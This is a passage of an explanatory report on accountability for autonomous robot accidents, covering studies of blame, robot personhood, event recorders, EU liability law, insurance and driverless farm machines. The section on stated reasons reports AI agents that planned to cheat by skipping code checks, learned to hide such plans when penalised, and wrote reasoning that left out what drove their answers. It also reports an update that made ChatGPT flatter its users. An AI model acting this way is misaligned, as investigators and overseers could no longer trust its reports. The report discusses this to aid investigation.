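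During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water level in a critical tank, and managers had left a recurring filter problem unsolved. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

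In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. The aircraft crashed four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

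The Uber crash followed the same pattern. The car's software misclassified the pedestrian, and the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had failed to watch the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to absorb the blame mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity and they seem to have had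 a chance to prevent it.

Elish selected these case studies, so they cannot show how often this happens. The operators made mistakes in the first three cases, and how much blame they deserved is a matter of judgement. Still, the same pattern could occur under common ways of supervising robots. A supervisor who approves 1,200 actions a day will sooner or later approve a harmful one, and the log will record that a person approved it. The deployer should therefore also record how much the supervisor could see, how long they had to decide and how many other robots they were watching.

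### Experiments on blame

Experiments confirm part of Elish's account. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to divide the blame for imagined crashes that killed a pedestrian while a person and an automated system shared control of the car. When only one of the two made an error, people blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less. When a supervisor misses a robot's mistake, both have made errors, so people may judge the robot too leniently.

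In 2022, Peng Liu and Yong Du reported four experiments with just over 1,000 participants, in which people judged a crash more harshly if the automation caused it than if the human driver did, and put more blame on the automation and its creators. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result from Awad and colleagues, because Liu and Du compared crashes with a single cause, while Awad and colleagues found the leniency only where person and machine had both failed.

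In a 2006 experiment based on a hospital delivery robot, Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds found that when the robot was more autonomous, people blamed it more and blamed themselves and the other people involved less. Advertising a robot as thinking for itself may therefore deflect blame from the supplier's own decisions.

People can blame the robot itself. In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students play a game with a humanoid robot, which wrongly told them that they had not found enough objects to win a $20 prize. Afterwards, 65 per cent held the robot morally accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more accountable than they would have held a vending machine.

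None of these experiments used a robot that set its own subgoals, and most relied on imagined accidents or minor losses. They also measured whom people blame, which can differ from who deserves blame.

### The robot as a moral agent or legal person

The students' reaction suggests filling the gap by holding the robot itself responsible, since it made the choice and no person did. In the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss replies that autonomy is not enough for responsibility. The machine would also have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions and make independent decisions, and she does not believe current systems meet these conditions. Sebastiano Panichella, who tests robots and drones, answers that language models have passed the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a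 human in conversation, so one could argue that they make decisions. Hoffmann-Kolss responds that such a model has no opinions or desires of its own and imitates what people taught it.

Her reply does not fully settle the matter, because most of the unsafe actions in Alt's experiment followed a message in which the model had pointed out the hazard, which is at least an outward sign of awareness. But even if a robot understands danger, there is a practical objection to blaming it. Blame is supposed to express condemnation to somebody who can understand it, and to discourage them and others from doing the same again. An engineer can change a robot's behaviour without blaming it, by retraining it or adding a limit. Blaming the robot could also distract from the people who can make those changes.

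Legal personhood does not require consciousness. Companies are legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for robots in the long run, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

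The idea has some practical appeal. An injured picker could claim against the robot and its fund without proving whether the grower, the supplier or the model's developer was at fault. The status would also provide one fixed legal party when a robot changes owners or receives software from several companies.

More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics opposed the proposal in a 2018 open letter, partly because they thought it overestimated what robots could do. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in 2017 that people could use such robots to shield themselves from liability. For example, suppose the robot's fund holds €20,000 and the picker's injuries cost €150,000. If the robot alone is liable, she is left with €130,000 of the cost and its owner pays nothing more. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a scheme that only decides who pays can distract from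 preventing and explaining accidents.

The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The public seems to hold conflicting views. In two studies with about 3,500 participants, published by Gabriel Lima and colleagues in 2021, people wanted to punish automated agents for causing harm but doubted that punishment would deter them. They were also unwilling to let the agents own assets, which a robot would need to compensate anyone it harmed.

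Lawmakers could fix the scheme by making the owner or manufacturer pay whatever the robot's fund does not cover. The picker would then receive her full €150,000, but compulsory insurance for the owner could achieve the same result without making the robot a legal person.

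## Investigating an accident and compensating the injured

Somebody has to work out what the robot did and why before anyone can prevent a second accident or decide who should pay for the first. Suppose the supplier sold the weeding robot in March 2027, and it has since weeded bed 2 four times. Thistles keep coming back because seed blows in from a verge across the public footpath, so the planner adds a new step, "remove the thistles at their source". At 10.42 the robot leaves the field, although crossing the map boundary should have cut the power to its wheels. On the footpath it runs into a walker who is crouching to tie her bootlace, and breaks her ankle.

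### The first hours

The people on the scene should act in roughly this order:

1. Stop the robot, cut the power to its tools and help the walker. If there is time, photograph where the robot stands before moving it.
2. Block software updates and switch off learning, so that the robot is the same the next morning.
3. Have someone independent copy the robot's records before anyone restarts it. The grower and the supplier may both have to pay, so neither should hold the only copy.
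4. Ask the supplier and the language model's developer, in writing, to keep their own logs and the exact version of the planner that was running.
5. Take the names of witnesses, and measure the tyre tracks before it rains.

Investigators can then reconstruct what the robot sensed, which subgoal it held and why it held it.

### What an event recorder holds

An event recorder is a protected log of what the robot sensed, planned and did, kept for investigators. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on the aircraft flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expected it to store the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning, so that an investigator could discover exactly why the robot had decided wrongly. That is realistic for a symbolic planner, whose states are statements an engineer can read, but much less so for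 a neural network. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) notes that the usual explanation tools account for single predictions and cannot reconstruct the series of decisions that led to an accident.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard. Their recorder can store sensor readings, camera frames, typed commands, and a code for each decision with the reason for it. It can also store what the robot told each motor to do and what the motor did. An investigator can compare the two to see whether the robot told its wheels to turn or they turned without an order. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't disturb the robot.

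The draft has three weaknesses for a robot that sets its own subgoals. First, nearly all the operational fields are optional, including those for decisions and reasons. Second, new records overwrite the oldest when the memory is full. A recorder that holds 36,000 records and writes one a second covers ten hours. That is enough for the footpath accident but not for the fire beside the charger, because the robot had dropped the weeds there days earlier. Third, the checksum on each record detects accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum.

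A buyer should therefore ask for digitally signed records and a second, longer log of subgoals, the instructions and pictures they were based on, approvals, alerts, blocked actions and software versions. Everything in this log except the pictures takes up little space. The pictures will include passers-by, so the deployer also needs rules on who may look at them.

### A mock investigation

In February 2024, Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged an accident to find out how useful such a recorder is (*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, 2024). Volunteers played warehouse workers, one of them in a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer lift. In the script, the wearer quarrels with his supervisor, who falls and hurts his back. The wearer then keeps lifting alone, against advice, until a box drops on his face. Two investigators who did not know the script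 interviewed everyone and studied the log, which held 12 readings per second.

Every reading in the log dropped to zero at the moment of the fall, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, although the manager had blamed the wearer's nerves. The investigators were much less sure about the quarrel. The log showed no arm movement that would fit a push, but the muscle-sensor readings were missing because of a real fault that day.

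A row of zeros could also mean that the recorder has failed. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators found the data hard to read and wished they had looked at it before the interviews. They also warned that a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. Software could make the data easier to read. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends a time slider and a three-dimensional replay of the robot's movements.

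This was a single exercise, and the organisers had cut the power themselves. The exoskeleton chose no subgoals, so the exercise could not test whether investigators can use a recorder to explain one.

### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

The footpath log might contain an explanation, such as "Thistles on the verge are reseeding bed 2", but investigators should check it before relying on it. A language model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, and they may not match the computation that led to the action.

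Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured the mismatch in 2025 by adding hints to test questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Both models are now old and neither was controlling a robot, so the percentages may not apply to a current planner.

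Training can make an agent's written reasoning a less reliable record of why it acted. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. When developers penalise a model for writing such plans, it can learn to hide them and still misbehave. Written reasoning remains worth keeping, but investigators should ask the supplier whether anyone trained the model to make that reasoning look better.

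Reasoning that the planner wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, which may be plausible but wrong. Replaying the decision provides better evidence than either. Investigators give the same version of the planner the same inputs many times, then change one thing and repeat the test. Suppose it decides to cross the footpath in 17 of 20 replays, but in only 1 of 20 after investigators remove the thistles from the image. The thistles influenced the choice, whatever the planner wrote. If adding "stay inside the field" to the instruction also reduces the crossings to 1 in 20, the wording of the instruction contributed too.

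A replay is possible only if the supplier has kept the old version and the complete inputs. It also covers only the planner. The vision-language-action model that drove the wheels outputs no explanation of its actions, so investigators have to compare the camera images it received with the robot's movements.

### From the last mistake to the causes

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of accidents with AI agents into system factors, such as training; contextual factors, such as an unclear task; and cognitive errors, such as misreading a situation. The errors come last in the chain and usually have causes in the other two groups. Their framework is for software agents, but it adapts easily to the footpath:

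| Possible cause | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Did an update remove the boundary cut-off? | Software versions, record of blocked actions |
| Training | Had the person detector learned mainly from people standing up? | Camera frames, detector output, training records |
| Instruction | Would a clearer limit have changed the plan? | Replays |
| Site | Did trees disturb the satellite signal? | Logged position compared with the tyre tracks |
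| Supervision | Did an alert reach the grower in time? | Alert times, what was on the screen, number of robots supervised |

An accident may have more than one cause. In the self-driving taxi accident in San Francisco, Yang and colleagues trace the planner's mistake to software that had misjudged the scene. Causes can also be hard to separate. After an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem.

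### Who should investigate

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) points out that after most robot accidents, the people affected depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what went wrong. The manufacturer may also lack the tools to investigate. Aviation has had independent national investigators since 1915. They ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again, and they leave blame and liability to others. In the European Union, the information they collect during a major investigation may be used only for safety, so that people will speak openly.

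Most reporting of AI incidents is voluntary, and a company has little reason to offer an account that could help someone sue it. Ezell and colleagues find that the public databases usually lack sensitive information such as an agent's written reasoning, which makes it hard to establish a cause.

Voluntary reporting is still better at collecting minor events and near misses, because people report more when doing so carries less risk for them. Staff of the English National Health Service report over 2 million safety incidents a year, and only about one in 40 causes moderate harm or worse. No national agency could investigate them all. A sensible system would require independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries, give investigators the power to demand logs and replays, and take confidential reports of everything else.

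The aviation model makes it harder for the walker to get evidence for her claim. Lawmakers could protect what witnesses tell the safety investigators but let her have a copy of the robot's log, since the robot would record the same information whether or not a court could read it.

### Three routes to compensation

The walker can try to show that someone was at *fault*, which here usually means negligence. She has to prove that the grower or the supplier failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. Legal fault is narrower than moral blame, but this kind of claim also fails if nobody could reasonably have prevented the accident.

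She can also claim that the robot was a *defective product*. She must prove the defect, but the manufacturer then has to pay even if it was careful.

Under the third route, *liability without fault or defect*, she has to prove only that something in the defendant's charge injured her. French law makes whoever has custody of a thing liable for the harm it causes, which would probably cover the grower's robot, but many countries limit such liability to particular sources of danger, such as cars or animals.

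### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products sold or first used after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. A robot sold earlier stays under the old rules even if it injures someone years later, though a substantial modification can make it count as a new product.

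Software is a product under the Directive, whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server, and its developer is a manufacturer. If a defect in the language model made the robot defective, the walker could therefore claim against the model's developer as well as the robot's supplier. Free open-source software shared outside a business is exempt, but a supplier that builds planning software of this kind into its robot is liable for the software's defects.

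A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Under one recital, which fits robots that choose their own subgoals almost exactly, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A supplier cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in the manual, or by proving that the defect arose after the sale if it came from software or updates under the supplier's control.

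The walker still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the Directive helps her in two ways. If she presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, and can require it in an understandable form. The court must also presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The supplier fails to disclose the evidence.
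- The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. One example is a robot that lacks the logging the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use.

If the case is so complex that proving a defect, or its link to the injury, would be excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions.

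The supplier also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. It would have a weak-looking case if it could argue only that nobody could have predicted a trip to the thistles, because the defect would be a boundary that fails to hold, and a test can discover that whatever subgoal takes the robot there. Countries may drop the defence, and Finland's draft does so, according to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026).

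The Directive works only through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's count from late summer, found the 27 member states in these positions:

| Progress | States |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
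| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No publicly known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to pass their laws in the autumn, so the first row has probably grown. In a state that is late in passing its law, the walker generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

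### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive does not cover claims against a grower who only uses the robot. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

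Members of the European Parliament argued over the withdrawal on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake" and that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. The Commission stood by its decision, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) adds that responsibility is hard to assign when several companies contribute to one system.

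Kokalari's reply does not fully answer the point, because the AI Act sets duties for companies but does not give an injured person a right to damages. The new Product Liability Directive is a better argument for the withdrawal, since it already gives victims disclosure of evidence and presumptions against manufacturers. A gap remains for people harmed by a deployer's carelessness or by a system still in testing. If the grower ignored an alert, the walker has to prove it with whatever evidence her national courts let her obtain.

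### The United States

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Manufacturers are generally liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but many states require a victim who claims the design was faulty to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Each side can usually demand the other's documents before trial, and juries can add punitive damages.

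In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which one of its cars, with Autopilot driver assistance switched on, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her companion. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Under the EU Directive, by contrast, a manufacturer whose defective product helps to cause an injury is liable to the victim for the whole loss and must try to recover the driver's share itself, but the Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

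Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to treat AI systems much as medieval English law treated dogs. They sort systems into four categories by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held to account for them. Pomeranians are low-risk systems with a clear owner, such as a chatbot. Pit bulls are dangerous systems under human control, which need closer regulation. Foxes are low-risk systems without an owner, and wolves are dangerous ones that nobody controls. The weeding robot would be a pit bull, so a court would look for an accountable owner. But the classification gives no rule for dividing compensation between the grower who keeps the robot and the supplier who can change its behaviour overnight.

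### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurance can pay the walker even if the grower has no savings. An insurer that has paid her can often take over her claim against the supplier, as the EU Directive allows. Insurers can also require an event recorder before they cover a robot. But the grower may not be covered. EU rules on compulsory motor insurance exclude vehicles that cannot exceed 14 kilometres an hour, and a farm's general policy may exclude autonomous machines or accidents outside the field.

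Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so it does not compensate victims of accidents for which nobody is liable. An accident policy or a public fund can compensate them, and the EU Directive lets member states use such funds when nobody is liable or the liable party cannot pay.

Insurers also need past claims to set a price. If one robot in 1,000 causes a €30,000 injury each season, the expected cost is €30 per robot. But if insurers know only that the rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected cost could be anywhere from €3 to €300. One faulty update could also cause injuries on many farms in the same week, so insurers can't rely on their usual assumption that losses are independent.

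### The walker's claim

The walker has lost €30,000 in wages and medical costs. What she must prove, and the entries that matter most, depend on the route:

| Route | Defendant | What she must prove | Decisive entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Grower | Carelessness that caused the injury | Who last changed the boundary map; when an alert arrived and what the grower did |
| Fault | Supplier | Carelessness in design, testing or updating | Test results for the installed version; earlier reports of the same failure |
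| Product defect | Supplier, or the maker of a defective component | Defect, injury and the link between them, with the help of presumptions | Whether the cut-off was active at 10.42; whether the detector registered her |
| No fault or defect | Grower, where national law allows it | That the robot in the grower's charge injured her | Position and wheel movements at 10.42 |

Suppose the log shows that an update nine days earlier had replaced the cut-off with a sentence in the planner's instructions. The product claim is then strong, because the public can expect a weeding robot to stay in its field and the supplier made the change itself. The grower was probably not careless, because they had no way of noticing the change.

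Now suppose the cut-off worked, but the grower had redrawn the map to include the verge. Her claim against the grower would then be stronger than her claim against the supplier. She may still win against the supplier if the detector missed her because she was crouching, as people on a footpath sometimes do. In that case the grower's mistake would not reduce what the supplier owes her, though the supplier could seek a contribution from the grower under national law.

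If there is no log, the outcome depends largely on which records the law required. A robot without the required logging is presumed defective, but a missing reason for the subgoal carries little weight if no rule required one to be recorded. The injured woman does not have to prove why the planner chose the thistles under any of these routes. She needs to show only that the robot was where it should not have been or that it failed to stop for her. The supplier still needs to find out why the planner chose them in order to prevent another accident.

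An injured person has three years to bring a product claim, counted from when she knew or should have known of the injury, the defect and whom to sue. But the Machinery Regulation requires records of a learning robot's safety-related decisions to be kept for only one year, so her lawyer should ask for them within weeks.

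## Applying the steps to farms

The weeding robot in the earlier examples makes more of its own choices than almost any machine a farmer could buy in 2026. Most farm machines on sale choose only their movements, within a job that people have planned. A farmer therefore needs to find out which choices a particular machine makes and which the supplier's staff make remotely.

### What farm machines decide in 2026

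John Deere sells equipment that lets some of its tractors till a field with nobody in the cab. Kramer (2026), in *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage*, interviewed a product manager at a dealership that sells the equipment. People map the field boundary beforehand by driving it, attach the tillage tool, set up the turns and choose the starting point. They then get out, walk about 45 metres away and start the tractor from a phone. After that, the tractor's main decision is whether it can keep going. John Deere says that 16 cameras cover every direction and that software takes about 100 milliseconds to judge whether an area is safe to drive over.

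If the tractor stops because of dust, it restarts by itself when the air clears. If an object blocks its way, the tractor sends five pictures to staff at Blue River, a company John Deere owns, who decide whether it should drive round the object or wait for the farmer. If the tractor meets a person or a vehicle, somebody has to come back to the field to restart it. So when a farmer sees the tractor steer round a fallen branch, Blue River staff may have made that decision.

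Weeding machines differ in how they tell crops from weeds. *An economic, environmental, and social analysis of autonomous mechanical weeding* (Maritan, Spykman and colleagues, 2025) examines the FarmDroid FD20 on sugar beet. This robot sows the crop itself, using satellite positioning to place each seed to within 8 millimetres. It later uses positioning again to hoe around the crop, so it doesn't have to recognise weeds. It would hoe out the grower's July clover because it had not sown any clover there.

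Other machines use cameras to classify each plant and move blades in and out of the row. Many of these robots are attachments for ordinary tractors, so they still have a driver. A trained technician operates the laser weeder that Rutgers University has been testing (Rutgers, 2025).

Harvesting robots decide which fruit is ripe enough and how to reach it, but the grower sets the standard of ripeness. A spraying drone usually follows a route that software calculated from a boundary the pilot marked. A milking robot identifies each cow, checks the farmer's settings to see whether she is due for milking, and finds her teats with a camera or laser.

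None of these machines would add "move the hose off bed 6" to its own plan, but research is heading that way. idw's *Robots in the Greenhouse Listening Out for Instructions* (2026) describes a project in Bonn and Taiwan that combines language models with vision-language-action models so that plant experts can instruct greenhouse robots in ordinary speech. The project aims to build a demonstrator, not yet a product. Deployers of machines on sale today should worry less about strange subgoals than about recognition errors, badly drawn boundaries and remote help that arrives late.

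### Results in the field

Independent trials show that these machines can weed well and still damage the crop. In *A comparative applied analysis of six robotic-assisted weeding systems in sugar beets*, Kimmel, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) tested two driverless machines and four tractor attachments on dry, weedy soil in Germany in June 2024. Within the rows, two hoeing machines removed up to 80 per cent of the weeds, compared with 67 per cent for ordinary spraying. Between the rows, the best machines removed more than 90 per cent, about the same as spraying.

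One of the driverless machines, the Farming GT, uprooted 5.5 per cent of the beet plants, the highest rate in the trial. At the sowing density the researchers used, that would be about 5,800 plants per hectare if every seed had come up. Hoeing also buried up to 33 per cent of the plants without killing them. The trial probably overstates how well hoeing removed weeds compared with spraying, because the researchers counted weeds one day after hoeing but 14 days after spraying. Any hoed weed that later grew back from its root would have counted as removed.

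Lasers did less damage to crops in the trials that Rutgers (2026) summarises, injuring about 1 per cent of peas and 2 to 3 per cent of spinach and beets. They reduced the weight of weeds by more than 97 per cent compared with untreated plots, but worked best on seedlings with no more than two leaves, were less reliable on grasses and were slower than spraying. In Growing Produce's *Laser Weed Control in the Farm Field*, a University of California adviser says lasers reduce hand-weeding hours but do not eliminate them.

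Harvesting results can depend even more on the surroundings. In 2020, Boaz Arad and colleagues reported that their sweet pepper robot picked 61 per cent of the fruit when the crop conditions suited it and 18 per cent in the unmodified greenhouse. Newer robots probably do better, but a grower should still ask how the supplier prepared the plants for a demonstration.

Most available figures on driverless tractors come from sellers. Seven of the dealership's customers used the John Deere system in autumn 2025. Their tractors worked on about 70 days, and on almost half of those days they ran for at least five hours, sometimes with breaks. The product manager admits that in 2024 the tractors often stopped when they shouldn't have.

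Running time does not show how often somebody had to step in. A tractor that stops for help ten times in five hours needs two interventions an hour. That may be fine if remote staff clear each stop quickly. In an early version of John Deere's system, several reviewers cleared a false alarm in about 23 seconds, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor*. The same rate is much less convenient if the farmer has to drive back each time. A buyer should ask for the number of interventions per hour, divided into those the supplier's staff handled and those that brought someone to the field.

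The same figure can be used to check claims about staffing. John Deere's *Getting Started with Autonomous Tillage* suggests that one person can manage several machines, and Hampton reports in *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors* that one person watches up to eight GUSS orchard sprayers. For one person to handle eight, the fan-out formula requires each sprayer to run alone for at least seven minutes for every minute of help it needs.

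Evidence on detecting people and animals is much thinner than evidence on weeds. John Deere's product page gives the cameras' decision time, 100 milliseconds, but not how often they miss a person. A tractor moving at 10 kilometres an hour travels 28 centimetres in that time, before its brakes begin to act. In a 2014 experiment, Peter Christiansen and colleagues used a thermal camera to look for animals, because mowers kill many that hide in grass. The method's accuracy fell from about 85 per cent at heights of 3 to 10 metres to 75 per cent at 10 to 20 metres.

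Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* reports that a California committee found almost no hard data on injuries involving driverless tractors anywhere, largely because reporting systems do not separate autonomous tractors from ordinary ones. The lack of recorded injuries is therefore weak evidence that driverless tractors are safe.

### Standards and permits

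ISO 18497 is the main international safety standard for these machines. Its first part, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), covers design principles, including those for start-up, warning signals, monitoring and faults. The other three parts cover obstacle protection, the zones in which a machine may work alone, and testing.

ISO (2024) calls a function "autonomous" if it runs without an operator for a whole cycle of work, even if it follows fixed rules. Buyers should therefore not assume that an autonomous tractor chooses its own subgoals, since one that drives the same lines every day can qualify. The standard excludes forestry and public roads, so it does not cover a tractor while it crosses a public lane between two fields. It mainly addresses injury to operators and bystanders and leaves the farmer to set limits on crop damage. It is voluntary unless a law requires it.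 In the European Union, the binding requirements come from the 2006 machinery directive until the Machinery Regulation replaces it in January 2027.

California is the only US state where a law on operators prevents John Deere's dealers from selling the system. The rule, which dates from the 1970s, requires self-propelled farm machines to have an operator at the controls. An operator may leave the driving position only if they stay within about 3 metres of the controls and the machine goes no faster than 3.2 kilometres an hour (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, accepts driverless machines only where no workers are in the danger zone.

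The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board has refused two petitions to change the rule. In its 2022 decision, the board quoted Cal/OSHA's view that the rule applies to self-driving tractors, although its wording does not mention them. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* reports that several members also objected that the company behind the petition, Monarch Tractor, had left farmworkers' unions out of its trial. The board decided to wait for the results of that trial, but in November 2025 Monarch filed notices laying off 97 workers.

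Cal/OSHA's staff have since drawn up four options:

- allow only light, slow machines near workers
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing
- approve each machine before sale and require prompt reports of accidents and near misses
- make no new rule for now

The old rule still stood on 31 August 2026, and the board had not formally proposed a change.

Michael Miiller, who represents winegrape growers, says unions want safety data from California farms but the rule prevents anyone from collecting it. That is true of data from ordinary work among employees, but manufacturers could stage thousands of encounters with dummies in an empty field and hand over the pictures from every stop their tractors make in other states. Neither would fully replace experience with real crews, who bend, kneel and walk behind machines in ways a tester may not think of, but both would give the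 board much more data than it has now.

Limiting weight and speed makes sense as a starting point. The vineyard robots that The Mendocino Voice describes weigh about 410 kilograms, roughly a tenth as much as a tractor with a sprayer. If the tractor also drives three times as fast, it carries 90 times as much energy into a collision. But a light robot can still injure someone with a hoe or with the ultraviolet lamps that the vineyard robots use against mildew, so a weight limit needs a separate rule for tools.

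Spraying drones need permission to fly and to spray. In the United States, operators have needed an agricultural aircraft certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, plus an exemption if the drone weighs 25 kilograms or more. In August 2025 the agency proposed a new system of permits for flights beyond the pilot's sight, including farm work. The European Union's 2009 pesticide directive generally banned aerial spraying but allowed exceptions, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed making exceptions easier to get for drones. If a permit names the area and the chemical, a drone that chose to spray a weedy verge outside that area would breach it.

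### Who gains and who bears the risk

Driverless machines can make farm work safer. Tractor rollovers are a leading cause of death on American farms, and a driverless tractor has no one on board to be crushed. Robots can also keep people away from pesticides and take over work that injures their backs.

However, the people who do that work may lose their wages. For organic sugar beet, Maritan and colleagues assume 144 hours of hand weeding per hectare each year without a robot and 21.6 hours with one. At the wage they use, workers would earn about €1,930 less per hectare. Robohub's *Robot farmers could improve jobs and help fight climate change* (2021) cites one project's estimate that robots might eventually reduce the number of farm workers needed by up to 40 per cent, and the hope of Britain's National Farmers' Union that digital technology will attract young, skilled workers. Seasonal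 weeders will not benefit from skilled jobs unless somebody pays for their training.

How a machine affects farmers' own time depends on what it replaces. The dealership's product manager describes a customer who left his tractor running and went to his daughter's volleyball game. But Maritan and colleagues calculate that the FD20 would increase the family's working hours, because somebody has to supervise it, free it when it gets stuck and move it between fields. Both can be true, because a driverless tractor replaces a person who would sit in the cab all day, while the FD20 replaces either a quick round of spraying or work that hired labourers did.

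Less spraying benefits neighbours, wildlife and workers, but the farmer may have to pay for it. Kimmel and colleagues cite a 2024 trial in which camera-guided spraying cut herbicide use by more than 60 per cent with similar results. In Maritan and colleagues' model, a typical conventional farm in Bavaria loses €2,750 a year with the weeding robot and makes a profit of €8,663 with ordinary spraying. The model also shows the robot raising an organic farm's profit from €7,577 to €10,373. If the public wants conventional farmers to switch, a subsidy would be fairer than expecting each of them to give up about €11,400 a year.

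Walkers and neighbours get less protection than employees. A county official told The Mendocino Voice that a field without employees is not a workplace under California's rule, although Cal/OSHA has not confirmed this. Such a field can still contain a walker, a child or someone asleep. The official's office keeps no register of these machines, so a neighbour cannot look up which ones are working next door. A farmer cannot ask every passer-by for consent but can put up signs with the working hours and a phone number, keep the machine well away from footpaths and agree with neighbours on the times it runs.

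Farm animals cannot consent or complain, so people have to look for signs that a machine's routine suits them badly. Milking robots let cows choose when to be milked, which benefits many of them. But in 1996 Ketelaar-de Lauwere and colleagues found that low-ranking cows waited longer in front of the robot than high-ranking ones and came more often after midnight. The herd's average milk yield would not reveal this. A farmer should check waiting times for each cow, and still walk among the herd every day, because the robot takes away the chance to notice a limp while milking by hand.

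Farmers who buy a driverless tractor already depend on its supplier. John Deere's system works only with certain John Deere tools, and its tractors rely on remote staff when something blocks the way. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) lists poor rural connectivity among the obstacles to adoption, and a tractor that needs remote help has to wait when the connection fails. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission and two states sued John Deere, alleging that it kept essential repair software from farmers and independent mechanics. The company disputes this.

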